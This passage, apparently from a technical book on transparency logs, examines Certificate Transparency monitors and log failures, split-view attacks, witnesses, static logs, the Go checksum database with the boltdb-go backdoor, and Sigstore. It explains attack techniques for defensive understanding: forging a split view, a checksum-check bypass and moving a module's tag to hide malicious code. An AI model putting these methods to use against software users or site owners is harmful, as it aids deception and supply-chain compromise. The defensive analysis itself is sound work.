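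An honest mistake needed only moderate luck to appear in the logs, because Fina routinely logged nearly all its website certificates. Perincic lists 33 valid certificates for payment services as the exceptions. A dishonest CA, or an intruder at Fina, could have skipped the logs. Cloudflare says it is working to extend the SCT requirement to DNS clients.

### How much do monitors miss?

Cloudflare had unusual resources and still missed twelve entries. Most site owners rely on somebody else to read the logs because there are too many entries for them to process. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that in 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million entries, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that by 2022 monitors faced about 15 million new entries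 a day. At the average entry size Li and colleagues measured, that is roughly 89 gigabytes a day.

An outside monitor indexes new certificates by name to answer searches or send alerts, but its customers can't easily tell whether it has left any out. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) points out that this arrangement needs "blind trust", even though Certificate Transparency was built to avoid it.

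Li and colleagues were the first to test the monitors systematically. In October 2018 they searched five of them for 6,000 domains: the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 random ones from the top million. They pooled the results, about 3 million certificates, and looked for gaps. No monitor returned a complete set for every domain.

Andrew Ayer, who had found the CrossCert certificates in 2017 and founded the monitoring company SSLMate, rejected the findings about his own service. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023), he said that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, and had counted precertificates as missing when his service returned the matching final certificate instead. He said they could not show him any valid certificate that it had missed. Ayer has a business to defend, but his objections are specific, and the researchers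 had adopted some of them before publication. Matt Palmer went further in the same discussion, arguing that a customer whose contract doesn't promise completeness has no grounds for complaint.

Sun and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, ran a better-designed test. They queried six monitors about nearly 4,000 domains over 52 days in early 2020. Repeating the searches let them separate certificates that a monitor was slow to show from those it never showed. They also excluded certificates that only one or two monitors had returned, with allowances for very new and short-lived ones. That left 964,050 unique certificates in their data:

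| Monitor | Missing at least once | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 80,841 (8.4%) | 0 |
| Google | 95,527 (9.9%) | 19,939 |
| Censys | 206,037 (21.4%) | 3,007 |
| SSLMate | 310,078 (32.2%) | 0 |
| Entrust | 621,520 (64.5%) | 517,837 |
| Facebook | 633,605 (65.7%) | 384,560 |

The figures in the middle column look alarming partly because they combine several problems. All of crt.sh's gaps came from delay. Most of SSLMate's came from searches that returned an error, so a user would at least have known the search had failed. This supports Ayer's defence of his service. Facebook's and Entrust's totals depend heavily on a few very large domains. Facebook's monitor lost certificates when results filled more than one page, which affected 116 domains, and Entrust cut off its results at 5,000. A small bank with a dozen certificates would have had neither problem.

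The more worrying bugs are those an attacker could exploit. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for www.facebook.com, though browsers treat the two names as the same.

Monitors' delays matter too, because the logs usually publish an entry within minutes. Almost all the certificates that monitors were slow to process appeared within 15 days on Censys, 6 on crt.sh, and 2 on SSLMate and Google. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) later found Censys much quicker, picking up most certificates soon after publication, though it was slower with Cloudflare's logs. However, the paper reported medians, so a minority of certificates could have taken much longer.

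These measurements are old, and some of the services have changed. Facebook fixed its paging error after the researchers reported it, and Google has suspended its search service. The tests covered searches for domain names, so they would not have exposed Cloudflare's failure to send alerts for IP addresses. They also can't show how often an owner ignores a correct alert.

Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that regularly run the same searches on several monitors and publish any differences in the results. A site owner could run a small one for a few domains. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a case closer to Cloudflare's, in which an owner finds a false certificate after a hired monitor raised no alarm. In its mathematical model, receipts can be used to test whether the monitor failed in its duty and to blame it separately from the CA.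 Such evidence would be useful under Palmer's contracts, but the analysis does not measure any monitor in operation.

### Shorter certificates and more alerts

The Fina certificates were valid for a year. The limit on new certificates is already down to 200 days, on its way to 100 and then, in 2029, to 47. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and replaces each one only on the day it expires. Each replacement puts two entries in the logs, one for the precertificate and one for the final certificate, without counting copies in other logs:

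| Certificate lifetime | New certificates a year | Log entries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 days | 1,825 | 3,650 |
| 100 days | 3,650 | 7,300 |
| 47 days | 7,766 | 15,532 |

If a CA also issued one false certificate for the company each year, the staff would have to find it among nearly eight times as many genuine ones as before. The logs as a whole will grow by less, because many sites already use short-lived certificates. A site that renews every 60 days today and every 30 days in 2029 will only double its entries.

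Short lifetimes limit the damage from a certificate that everybody overlooks. Three of Fina's were valid on the morning of 3 September 2025. With a 47-day limit, one would have expired in July and another at about 07:13 that morning, some four hours before Cloudflare's team saw the report. Unmitigated Risk favours still shorter limits for IP address certificates, since Let's Encrypt already limits them to about six days and Google to ten. But if a CA keeps repeating its mistake, as Fina did, each new certificate is valid for another full term. Monitors also have less time to be useful, since a 15-day delay uses up almost a third of a 47-day certificate's life.

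Cloudflare has since changed its alerts to cope with the volume. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, report that more than 650,000 customer domains use the service, which used to email customers about every routine renewal Cloudflare carried out for them. One customer had turned the alerts off on all their sites and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

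The obvious remedy was to suppress alerts for certificates that Cloudflare had ordered, but its alerting system could not recognise them in time. Cloudflare's ordering system receives only the final certificate, and by then the precertificate has already been logged and would have set off an alert. The engineers solved this by using the public key, which is the same in both. Cloudflare makes a new key pair for every certificate and now records a hash of the public key before it contacts the CA. When an entry appears in a log, the alerting system hashes the entry's public key and sends no alert if the result matches a recorded hash.

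This is similar to the test that uncovered the DigiNotar break-in, which compared issued certificates with the office's own records. It is also hard for an outsider to abuse. A false certificate containing one of Cloudflare's public keys would trigger no alert, but an attacker could not use it without the private key. The filter would not detect a thief who had stolen that private key, or an intruder who ordered certificates through Cloudflare's own system. Customers who obtain certificates elsewhere and upload them will still get an alert at each renewal, because Cloudflare has no earlier record of their keys.

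Fina's keys would not have matched anything in Cloudflare's records, so the filter would have let those alerts through. Someone would still have had to turn the alerts on, and the monitor would have had to cover IP addresses.

### What the logs tell attackers

Attackers can read the logs as easily as site owners can. If a company gets a certificate for payroll-test.bank.example, the name becomes public, and a stranger can learn from it that the server exists and roughly what it does. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, adds that people can mine certificates for usernames, email addresses, business relationships and unreleased products.

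In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) used a honeypot, a decoy set up to see who would probe it, and found that scanners were using the logs to choose targets within minutes of a certificate's issue. An attacker who scans thousands of new names needs only one badly protected server among them. Unmitigated Risk describes another use, in which an attacker searches the logs for CAs with a history of mistakes and picks a weak one to exploit.

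A company can avoid publishing individual subdomain names by using a wildcard certificate such as *.bank.example. But the servers that use it often share one private key, and a thief who steals the key from the least secure one can impersonate the rest. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed extending CT to support private subdomains.

An older idea was to redact names in the log by replacing the private part with a question mark. Sun and colleagues examined 42,269 redacted certificates and found that Facebook's and Google's monitors could not find a certificate if every name in it was redacted. A domain owner using those monitors to search for false certificates would have missed any redacted in this way.

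## When a log fails or shows different histories

Fina's certificates were recorded in logs that worked correctly. But a log's data can become corrupted, and its operator can lose control of the signing key or deliberately show different contents to different people. Anyone who downloads the log can detect corrupted data by recomputing the hashes. That check doesn't reveal whether someone has copied the key, and a person who sees only one version of a log can't tell that another exists.

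### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, the monitor run by Andrew Ayer's company SSLMate, raised an alert about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. It had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root hash, which did not match the one in DigiCert's signed checkpoint for that log size.

In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer describes tracing the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that a bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer hashed the certificate himself, then flipped each bit of the result in turn until he got a hash that was in the tree. The correct hash began with the byte b7, and the log had stored b6. He blamed a hardware fault, perhaps a cosmic ray.

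DigiCert could not repair the log. To make the entry match the signed root, it would have needed a certificate that produced the incorrect hash, and nobody knows how to construct one. Correcting the hash would have produced a second root for a log of the same size, which would look like tampering. By contrast, the operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, could correct the entries it was serving so that they matched its checkpoints, according to Ayer's message to the policy mailing list.

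The owner of the affected certificate had an SCT that nobody could verify, because an auditor looking for the correct hash would not find it. Strictly speaking, DigiCert had broken its promise to log the certificate, although anyone could download it from the log.

By Ayer's count, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without affecting web users. More of DigiCert's logs later had unrecoverable database failures, which DeBlasio (2022) reported in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the end of another log in the series in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

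### A key that may have been stolen

At 19:00 Mountain Standard Time on 2 May 2020, an attacker got into the machine that managed the servers for DigiCert's older CT2 log. DigiCert reported the break-in the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020). The machine ran Salt, a program for sending commands to many servers, and a newly disclosed flaw let strangers send those commands without logging in. The machine was exposed to the public internet because DigiCert's hosting company offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

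The attacker could have asked this machine for the log's signing key. Rowley thought it unlikely that the attacker had done so, because they had openly run other services there and would have needed to know how to request the key. But DigiCert had no proof otherwise, so it assumed that the attacker had the key. Matt Palmer asked what risk analysis had justified leaving the machine open to the whole internet. Other participants objected that he was trying to blame individuals, and the discussion ended without an answer.

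Consistency proofs can't reveal the theft of a log's key, because the thief can sign SCTs for false certificates without changing the log's tree. Somebody would discover the theft only by finding one of those SCTs and noticing that the certificate was missing from the log.

### How browsers retire a log

Chrome treats almost every log failure as if it were deliberate, because it can't tell an accident from an attack. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains why this does not break websites. Chrome "retires" the log and sets a cut-off time. SCTs embedded in certificates before then still count towards the number a certificate needs, if at least one other SCT comes from a log in good standing.

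Suppose a bank's certificate had one SCT from Yeti 2022 and another from a Google log. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) set the cut-off at 21 July 2021, and the bank did not have to do anything. But its certificate then depended on the Google log, and if that log had also failed before the certificate expired, the bank's site would have stopped working in Chrome.

Rejecting all of CT2's SCTs would have broken millions of certificates, so Chrome retired the log instead and kept accepting SCTs dated before a cut-off. It set the cut-off about 22 hours after the break-in. When a participant asked why, O'Brien replied that an earlier time would not have protected anyone. A thief could have backdated a forged SCT to before any cut-off, but Chrome would still have required a second SCT from a working log, which would have published the certificate if that log was honest.

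Ayer adds that the required number of SCTs exists mainly to make careless CAs include spares. The SCT from a working log is the one that shows the certificate is public. Even so, retiring a log weakens security, since an attacker with CT2's key would have needed to corrupt or deceive only one more log instead of two.

### Two histories that both pass

A dishonest operator can go further and run two versions of a log, which is known as a split view. In the eight-entry log from the earlier section, for example, the first seven entries are legitimate, but the operator prepares two versions of the eighth. One is an ordinary certificate with the hash h8, and the other is a false certificate for bank.example with the hash f8.

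```
shown to everyone else:  root  = H(h1234, H(h56, H(h7, h8)))
shown to the victim:     root' = H(h1234, H(h56, H(h7, f8)))
```

The operator signs both roots, each as the checkpoint of a log with eight entries. If the victim's software requests proof that the false certificate is in the log, the operator sends h7, h56 and h1234. Combining these with the false certificate's hash produces root', which matches the checkpoint the victim has.

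Meanwhile, the bank's monitor downloads all eight entries from the public version and computes the other root. The root matches the monitor's checkpoint, and the bank sees no false certificate. The next day both versions have grown. The victim and the bank each ask for a consistency proof, and both proofs pass because the log has only added entries to each version.

The deception fails as soon as somebody compares the two checkpoints. If they have the same size but different roots, anyone can use the operator's signatures on them to prove misconduct. If they have different sizes, the operator can't produce a consistency proof from one to the other. To avoid exposure, the operator has to keep the victim on the false version and away from everyone else's checkpoints indefinitely.

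Against most browsers this effort is unnecessary, because a dishonest log can simply break the promise in its SCT.

### Why browsers do not swap checkpoints

The obvious remedy was for browsers to share what they had seen. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three ways to do it. A browser could store the SCTs it received from a site and return them on a later visit, so a bank would receive the evidence if an attacker had impersonated it. Browsers could also pass checkpoints to each other through ordinary web servers, or send everything to an auditor they trusted with their browsing history.

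Eric Rescorla reviewed an earlier version for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and did not consider the mechanisms viable (Rescorla, 2017, *AD Review*). One problem was privacy. If a person visited a site at home and the browser later returned the SCTs from the office, without the person visiting the site again, the site could connect the two locations. An unusual checkpoint could also help identify the browser that carried it. The draft tried to limit this risk by letting browsers share only checkpoints from the last 14 days, a limit Rescorla called "a random number".

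He thought the role given to web servers was a "dealbreaker". The rest of CT was designed for site owners who would do almost nothing, but this part relied on their servers to collect the returned SCTs. An attacker could impersonate any site that didn't collect them, and most of its visitors would never find out.

Nordberg's slides for an IETF meeting in Singapore listed two auditing programs that used parts of the draft and no browser known to use any of it. The draft was last revised in January 2018, and the IETF's status page now marks it "Dead".

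### Checking a sample of connections

Chrome took a more centralised approach, in which browsers send evidence to Google. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) acknowledged that Chrome verified the signatures on SCTs but did not check that the logs had added the certificates as promised. From version 90, Chrome sent Google a sample of SCTs from users who had chosen "Enhanced Safe Browsing". *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) then announced a version for everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing.

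This version has to avoid telling Google every site a person visits. A Stanford lecture suggests k-anonymity, in which each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. According to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Chrome picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random for a sampled connection and skips it if it is on a list of popular SCTs that Google has already supplied. Otherwise, Chrome sends Google part of a hash. Google returns the rest of the hash for each matching entry it knows, and Chrome reports the SCT only if its own entry isn't among them.

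Tom Ritter, who co-wrote the abandoned draft, found a weakness in the proposed hash length. An attacker could generate many variants of a false entry until one matched the shortened hash of a genuine entry. DeBlasio agreed that the final hash would probably be longer.

Sampling detects mass attacks much better than targeted ones. Suppose Chrome checks one connection in 10,000, a rate invented for this example. An attack on 300,000 connections, roughly the number of addresses counted in the DigiNotar case, would almost certainly produce a report. An attack on 100 connections would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing one, and the attacker might block that report.

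The check also depends on Google, which compares each SCT with its own view of the logs. This makes it hard for a log operator to maintain a split view against Chrome's users as a group, unless it shows Google the false version too. Chrome doesn't run these checks for people who have turned off Safe Browsing, as DeBlasio confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023).

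Sampling allowed Google to give up some control. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) connects the end of that requirement to the new sampling checks, which work no matter who runs the log.

### Witnesses

Witnesses compare a log's checkpoints before users rely on them. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. After signing one side of a split view, an honest witness will refuse to sign the other, because no valid proof connects them.

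Users' software can then require signatures from several witnesses, say k from a fixed list of n. Two conflicting histories need 2k signatures in total. If every witness signed only one history, there would be at most n signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both.

With 7 of 10, that is 14 − 10 = 4. The attacker needs four dishonest or compromised witnesses to sign both histories, and must then trick three of the remaining six into signing one history and three into signing the other. A higher threshold makes this attack harder, but fewer witnesses can then go offline before the log stops working:

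| Signatures required from 10 witnesses | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of five, an operator could show each half of the witnesses a different history and get enough signatures for both, even if every witness were honest. The formula also holds only if all users have the same list of witnesses. If two people trusted entirely different witnesses, their software could accept conflicting histories without any witness signing both.

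The witnesses also have to fail independently. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices that volunteers keep in different places. The TrustFabric team operates all of them, so a mistake in its software could affect all 15. TrustFabric wants more independent organisations to take part.

An earlier network, OmniWitness, covered several software logs, including the Go checksum database, Sigstore and Sigsum. Its operators had trouble keeping every witness's list of logs up to date. As of 2026, witness-network.org provides shared lists that witnesses can download automatically. *Certificate Transparency*, a page from the small network company IPng Networks, lists a testing witness that refreshes its list every three minutes and a second witness for staging. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness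 and warns that it is likely to encounter bugs. Sigsum's release notes report added support for the same lists.

Sigsum already uses witness signatures when it checks proofs. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each user's software has a policy listing the logs and witnesses it trusts and how many witness signatures it requires. Chrome's rules for today's website certificates count SCTs instead, so a witness that refused to sign a CT log's checkpoint would not cause Chrome to reject a certificate.

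Like an auditor, a witness does not read the certificates, so it would have signed checkpoints that included Fina's twelve.

### Cheaper logs

More independent log operators would also make collusion harder, but running a log has been expensive. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) names five organisations whose logs record most of the world's certificates: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. Four of the five are CAs, and Cloudflare plans to become one, so the CAs are largely watching each other. If too many of their logs failed at once, CAs could not issue certificates that browsers would accept.

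In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) reported that Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run in the cloud. Each log kept 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and a test log failed when it reached the database software's limit of 16 tebibytes. People trying to download a whole log could overload it. Let's Encrypt could slow these downloads, but monitors would then take longer to find false certificates.

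The newer design, static CT, stores the tree in ordinary files called tiles, each with up to 256 hashes or certificates. A monitor downloads the files and computes the proofs itself. A full tile never changes, so the operator can keep copies on cheap storage and doesn't need a database to answer each query.

A static log adds a certificate to the tree before returning an SCT, so the SCT can include the certificate's position. Chrome allows these logs one minute to make an entry available, instead of 24 hours.

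Filippo Valsorda, who proposed the static log design, told Ristić that Tuscolo, the first such log, costs about $10,000 a year. Aas's figure for Let's Encrypt is not directly comparable, because it covers cloud charges for several logs, while Tuscolo runs on a single machine. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that one of Tuscolo's six-month logs closed with 100 per cent uptime by Google's measurement. Static logs can still fail, and IPng Networks retired one of its own because of a software bug.

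*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) allowed static logs from Chrome 134, but still required each certificate to have at least one SCT from an older log in case the new software failed. By November, three operators had static logs in Chrome's list, and *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping that requirement. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 February 2026.

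Slow access to logs affects more than monitoring, because Firefox builds its compact revocation list, CRLite, from them. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), a participant reported trouble reading several logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. Certificates with SCTs only from those logs reached CRLite "slowly, if at all".

### The case against static logs

MerkleMap, a monitoring company, refuses to support the new design. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage at Amazon's published price costs $27,600 a year, and says that Let's Encrypt's figure makes no sense. It adds that Amazon, which sells the storage that static logs use, sponsors Let's Encrypt. The multiplication is right, but it covers only disk space, and Aas also mentioned large database servers with fast disks and plenty of memory, which cost far more. MerkleMap's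 stronger objection is that Let's Encrypt gave no breakdown and did not mention bandwidth.

MerkleMap also objects that nobody can ask a static log for an inclusion proof using only a certificate's hash. Someone who has the SCT can read the entry's position from it and build the proof, so this mainly affects people who have a certificate without its SCT. Its complaint about process is harder to dismiss, because Static CT spread through Chrome's adoption without first going through the IETF.

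MerkleMap's security complaint concerns Sunlight, a program for running static logs. Sunlight creates its signing key from a 32-byte secret, and would accept 32 zeros. MerkleMap says a damaged file could therefore leave a log with a guessable key for years. That could happen if the file was damaged before the operator registered the log. If the file was damaged later, the new signatures would not match the key in browsers, and certificates would start to fail.

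Monitors that boycott static logs also put their customers at risk. DeBlasio warned that these monitors could miss certificates if an older log failed. MerkleMap says it will reconsider its boycott if static CT becomes dominant, but will still exclude logs that run Sunlight. MerkleMap would therefore not alert its customers to a false certificate recorded only in those logs, even though the certificate would be public.

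### Certificates that failed on Apple devices

A browser can reject a genuine website even when the logs work correctly, because Apple and Google keep separate lists of the logs they accept. Operators limit each log to certificates that expire within a certain period, usually six months. Certificates could last up to 398 days in November 2025, so CAs needed logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 by 29 November 2025.

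In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), Ayer reports that Google's own logs entered Chrome's list 40 days late because someone had set a timer to 70 days instead of 30. Two DigiCert logs, Sphinx and Wyvern, were in Chrome's list but missing from Apple's. Ayer could not tell whether DigiCert had forgotten to apply or Apple had been slow.

CAs could have avoided the problem by using only logs that both companies accepted. Ayer found 16 CAs that had issued certificates that some or all major browsers would reject, and only five had fixed their systems when he published. Cybertrust Japan also mistakenly left out the position that static logs add to their SCTs, which invalidated the signatures.

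In January 2026 a reader told Ayer that Safari was showing warnings for a relative's business website. GoDaddy had issued the site's certificate on 22 December with an SCT from Sphinx. The site's owner had done nothing wrong and had trouble reaching anyone at GoDaddy who understood the fault.

The CAs did not have to publish incident reports, because no policy required their certificates to satisfy browsers' CT checks. Google's June 2026 logging rule would not have required a report for the GoDaddy certificate either, since one entry in a log that Chrome accepts is enough to comply.

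### Building the log into issuance

Google is developing Merkle Tree Certificates to avoid sending large quantum-resistant signatures. They would also remove the separate step of collecting SCTs. Each quantum-resistant signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for today's elliptic-curve signatures, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare announces plans for post-quantum certificate authority*. Five would take up about 12 kilobytes instead of 320 bytes.

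If the browser already has the root that the CA signed for a batch of certificates, the website can send an inclusion proof instead. For a batch of about a million certificates (2^20), the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that it will be "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". The proof guarantees that the certificate is in a tree, but not that anyone else has seen that tree. An intruder at a CA could still create a split view by signing a separate root for one victim. Other organisations therefore need to check and sign the roots too, as witnesses do. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple will require three such cosignatures and limit these certificates to seven days.

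By the end of 2026, Google and Cloudflare had been testing the scheme on real connections, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each new one. Google planned to invite established CT log operators to issue the first public certificates in early 2027, and to admit other CAs from the third quarter.

Cloudflare intends to issue post-quantum website certificates from its own CA in the first quarter of 2027. Its applications to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending in September, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). On 4 December, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that Cloudflare had started this stage of its quantum-resistance work ahead of schedule (*Cloudflare ускоряет переход на постквантовую защиту интернета*, 2026). Let's Encrypt is also working on such certificates and received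 more than €1 million for that work from the Sovereign Tech Agency, according to Newsroom America.

Today's logs don't show how a CA confirmed that an applicant controlled a domain name. Google is considering a further change under which CAs would permanently publish that proof in a form anyone could verify. An outsider who found a suspicious certificate for bank.example could then check how the CA had approved it without asking the bank.

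## Software packages: the Go checksum database and Sigstore

Programmers build much of their software from packages that other people wrote, and they can't easily tell whether the files they download are the right ones. Transparency logs can hold file hashes as well as certificates, and two systems use them to address this problem. The Go checksum database records the hash of each package version, but not who published it. Sigstore records who signed which file.

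### One hash for each version

Go is a programming language developed at Google. Authors publish its packages, called modules, in ordinary code repositories on sites such as GitHub rather than in a central registry. The go command fetches each version by its tag, a label the author attaches to a particular state of the code. The author can later move the tag to different code.

The go command used to accept the files it received without fully checking that they were the right ones. In *Proposal*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) listed several people who could exploit this: someone intercepting the connection, someone who had broken into the code host, or a malicious author. A file called go.sum gave some protection by storing a hash of each module a project used, so the go command could later reject different code for the same version. But go.sum could not be used to check the first download of a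 version, and first downloads are frequent because programmers constantly add and upgrade modules.

To let the go command check a module's first download, Cox and Valsorda defined the right code as the code that everyone else gets. With this definition, nobody has to decide who wrote a module, and authors don't have to manage signing keys. Even a module's own authors can't change a version once it is in the log.

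Google runs the checksum database, which is in effect one go.sum file for all public modules, kept in a transparency log. Go has used it by default since version 1.13. When a programmer adds a module, the check works like this:

1. The go command downloads the module, either from its code host or from a proxy (a server that keeps copies), and hashes it.
2. It asks the database for the entry for that module and version. The database returns the recorded hash, the entry's position and a signed checkpoint. If the version is new to the database, the database first fetches the code itself and adds an entry.
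3. The go command downloads the parts of the tree it needs to check that the entry is in the log and that the checkpoint extends the last one it saved.
4. It compares the two hashes. If they match, it writes the hash to go.sum. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose an intruder at a code host wants to give one bank a payment module with a backdoor and everyone else the normal code. The log already has the hash of the normal code, so the bank's download fails. The intruder could try to get the backdoored code into the log first, but then every other user would receive it too, and any of them might notice.

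An attacker who also controlled the database could show the bank a split view, but the go command saves its latest checkpoint and fails the build if a later one conflicts with it. Clearing the stored modules does not delete that checkpoint. Cox and Valsorda considered having several organisations vouch for each module instead, with a majority needed to accept it. They rejected this because it would cost more and because an attacker who secretly took over a majority could still target one victim without leaving public evidence.

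The go command is stricter than a browser. Chrome accepts a log's promise to add a certificate, while the go command checks that the entry is already there. The delay is acceptable because the command contacts the database only when a project adds a module or changes a version. The command is also meant to stop if the database does not respond, because otherwise an attacker could get past the check by blocking the connection, as can happen with OCSP. The disadvantage is that Google can learn which modules a programmer is adding. A badly configured computer may also send Google the name of a company's private module, so companies have to list the modules that the go command should not look up.

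OSV's *GO-2026-4984* (2026), an entry published on 7 May 2026 in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to bypass the go command's checksum check. A proxy may relay the checksum database as well as the modules. It can't forge a hash, because the database signs its records, but it could return a reply with no entry for the module, and the go command would accept the download. The same attack worked for new versions of Go itself, which the go command can download and run automatically. The flaw affected people who used an untrusted proxy or checksum database, and the log could not protect them because the go command did not require an entry. Go fixed the flaw in versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3.

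### boltdb-go: the same malicious code for everyone

In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a malicious module that had passed the go command's check for more than three years. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how somebody copied BoltDB, a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on, and added a backdoor. The copy was at github.com/boltdb-go/bolt, which a programmer could mistake for the real address, github.com/boltdb/bolt. BoltDB's owners had archived the original, so people looking for a maintained version had a reason to try copies.

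The attacker published version 1.3.1 in November 2021, and Google's module mirror, the proxy that the go command uses by default, stored a copy. The attacker then changed the version's tag on GitHub to point to clean code. Anyone who reviewed the module on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but the go command kept installing the stored version. When a program opened its database, the backdoor connected to the attacker's server and ran whatever commands it received.

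The checksum database did what its designers intended. Everyone who installed version 1.3.1 got the same bytes, and those bytes contained a backdoor.

Boychenko blames the mirror's permanent storage for the malware's long life, though he still considers unchangeable versions a net benefit to security. In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, a 2026 post, the database's co-designer Valsorda instead blames the GitHub website, because it displays code without checking that it is what the go command installs. He is right about why reviewers missed the backdoor, but the mirror's copy kept new users exposed to it. Without that copy, the go command would have fetched the clean code from GitHub, found that its hash did not match the log, and stopped with an error. That would have protected new users and might have led somebody to investigate.

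Reviewers can avoid the trap by reading the files that the go command downloads. Valsorda has also built a website that displays a module's code from the mirror, though it currently does not check the log to confirm that the mirror sent the right file. He says a command to compare a local repository with the checksum database is in development. That comparison would have shown that the tag had moved.

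An alert from the log would probably not have reached the right people. BoltDB's owners could have monitored the log for new versions of their own module, but the copy had a different name, and the attacker who owned that name had authorised the entry. The owner of a name is the person best placed to spot a false entry for a website certificate, but that safeguard doesn't work for look-alike packages because the attacker owns the name.

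Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed every version of the copy as malicious the day after Socket's report. The listing does not change the log entry, so it protects people only if they or their tools check such lists. Boychenko does not say how many people installed the copy.

### Signing a package with a key that lasts minutes

A Go log entry doesn't identify a publisher, so a programmer who wants to know whether a package came from a particular project needs a signature. Traditionally, the project kept a private key for years, and users had to find out which public key belonged to the project. Anyone who stole the private key could sign malicious releases until somebody noticed.

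The 2022 research paper *Sigstore* proposed letting developers sign software with accounts they already had. In October 2022, the Linux Foundation announced in *Sigstore Announces General Availability at SigstoreCon* that Sigstore's free public service was ready for general use.

Suppose a project releases a Python package from an automated workflow on GitHub, a script that builds and publishes the package on GitHub's computers. Sigstore signs it in these steps:

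1. The workflow gets a login token from GitHub, a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow. A person signing by hand would log in through an identity provider such as Google.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in memory.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that links the key to the repository, and adds the certificate to a log. The certificate is valid for roughly ten minutes, according to Evertrust's *Sigstore*.
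4. The program signs the package.
5. It sends the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, and discards the private key.

The user's software checks that the signature matches the package, that the certificate came from Fulcio, and that Rekor has an entry for the signature. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects, such as the project's GitHub repository. Without this comparison, the software would accept a malicious package with a valid signature from an attacker, since anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine certificate for their own repository.

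A user may install the package years after its certificate expired, so the software has to check when the package was signed. If Fulcio issued the certificate at 14:00 and a trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed at 14:01, the signature will still be valid three years later. Someone who recovered the private key at 15:00 could make new signatures but could not get a timestamp from before the certificate expired. The key is never written to disk or used again, so an attacker has at most a few minutes to steal it while it is still useful.

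### Who could still sign in a project's name

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key, but developers still have to protect the accounts they use to sign. An attacker who takes over an account can request a new certificate from Fulcio at any time. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that Sigstore does not handle stolen accounts. It recommends two-factor authentication and relies on identity providers to block compromised accounts. A malicious or compromised identity provider could issue false tokens for any of its users.

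Fulcio could issue a false certificate, as DigiNotar's systems did for the intruder. Sigstore's *Security model* requires users' software to reject any Fulcio certificate that is not in the log, so a forger has to leave a public entry. Users also rely on the service that supplies the timestamps and on the system that distributes Fulcio's and Rekor's public keys. The threat model assumes that several monitors read the logs and exchange what they have seen to detect a split view.

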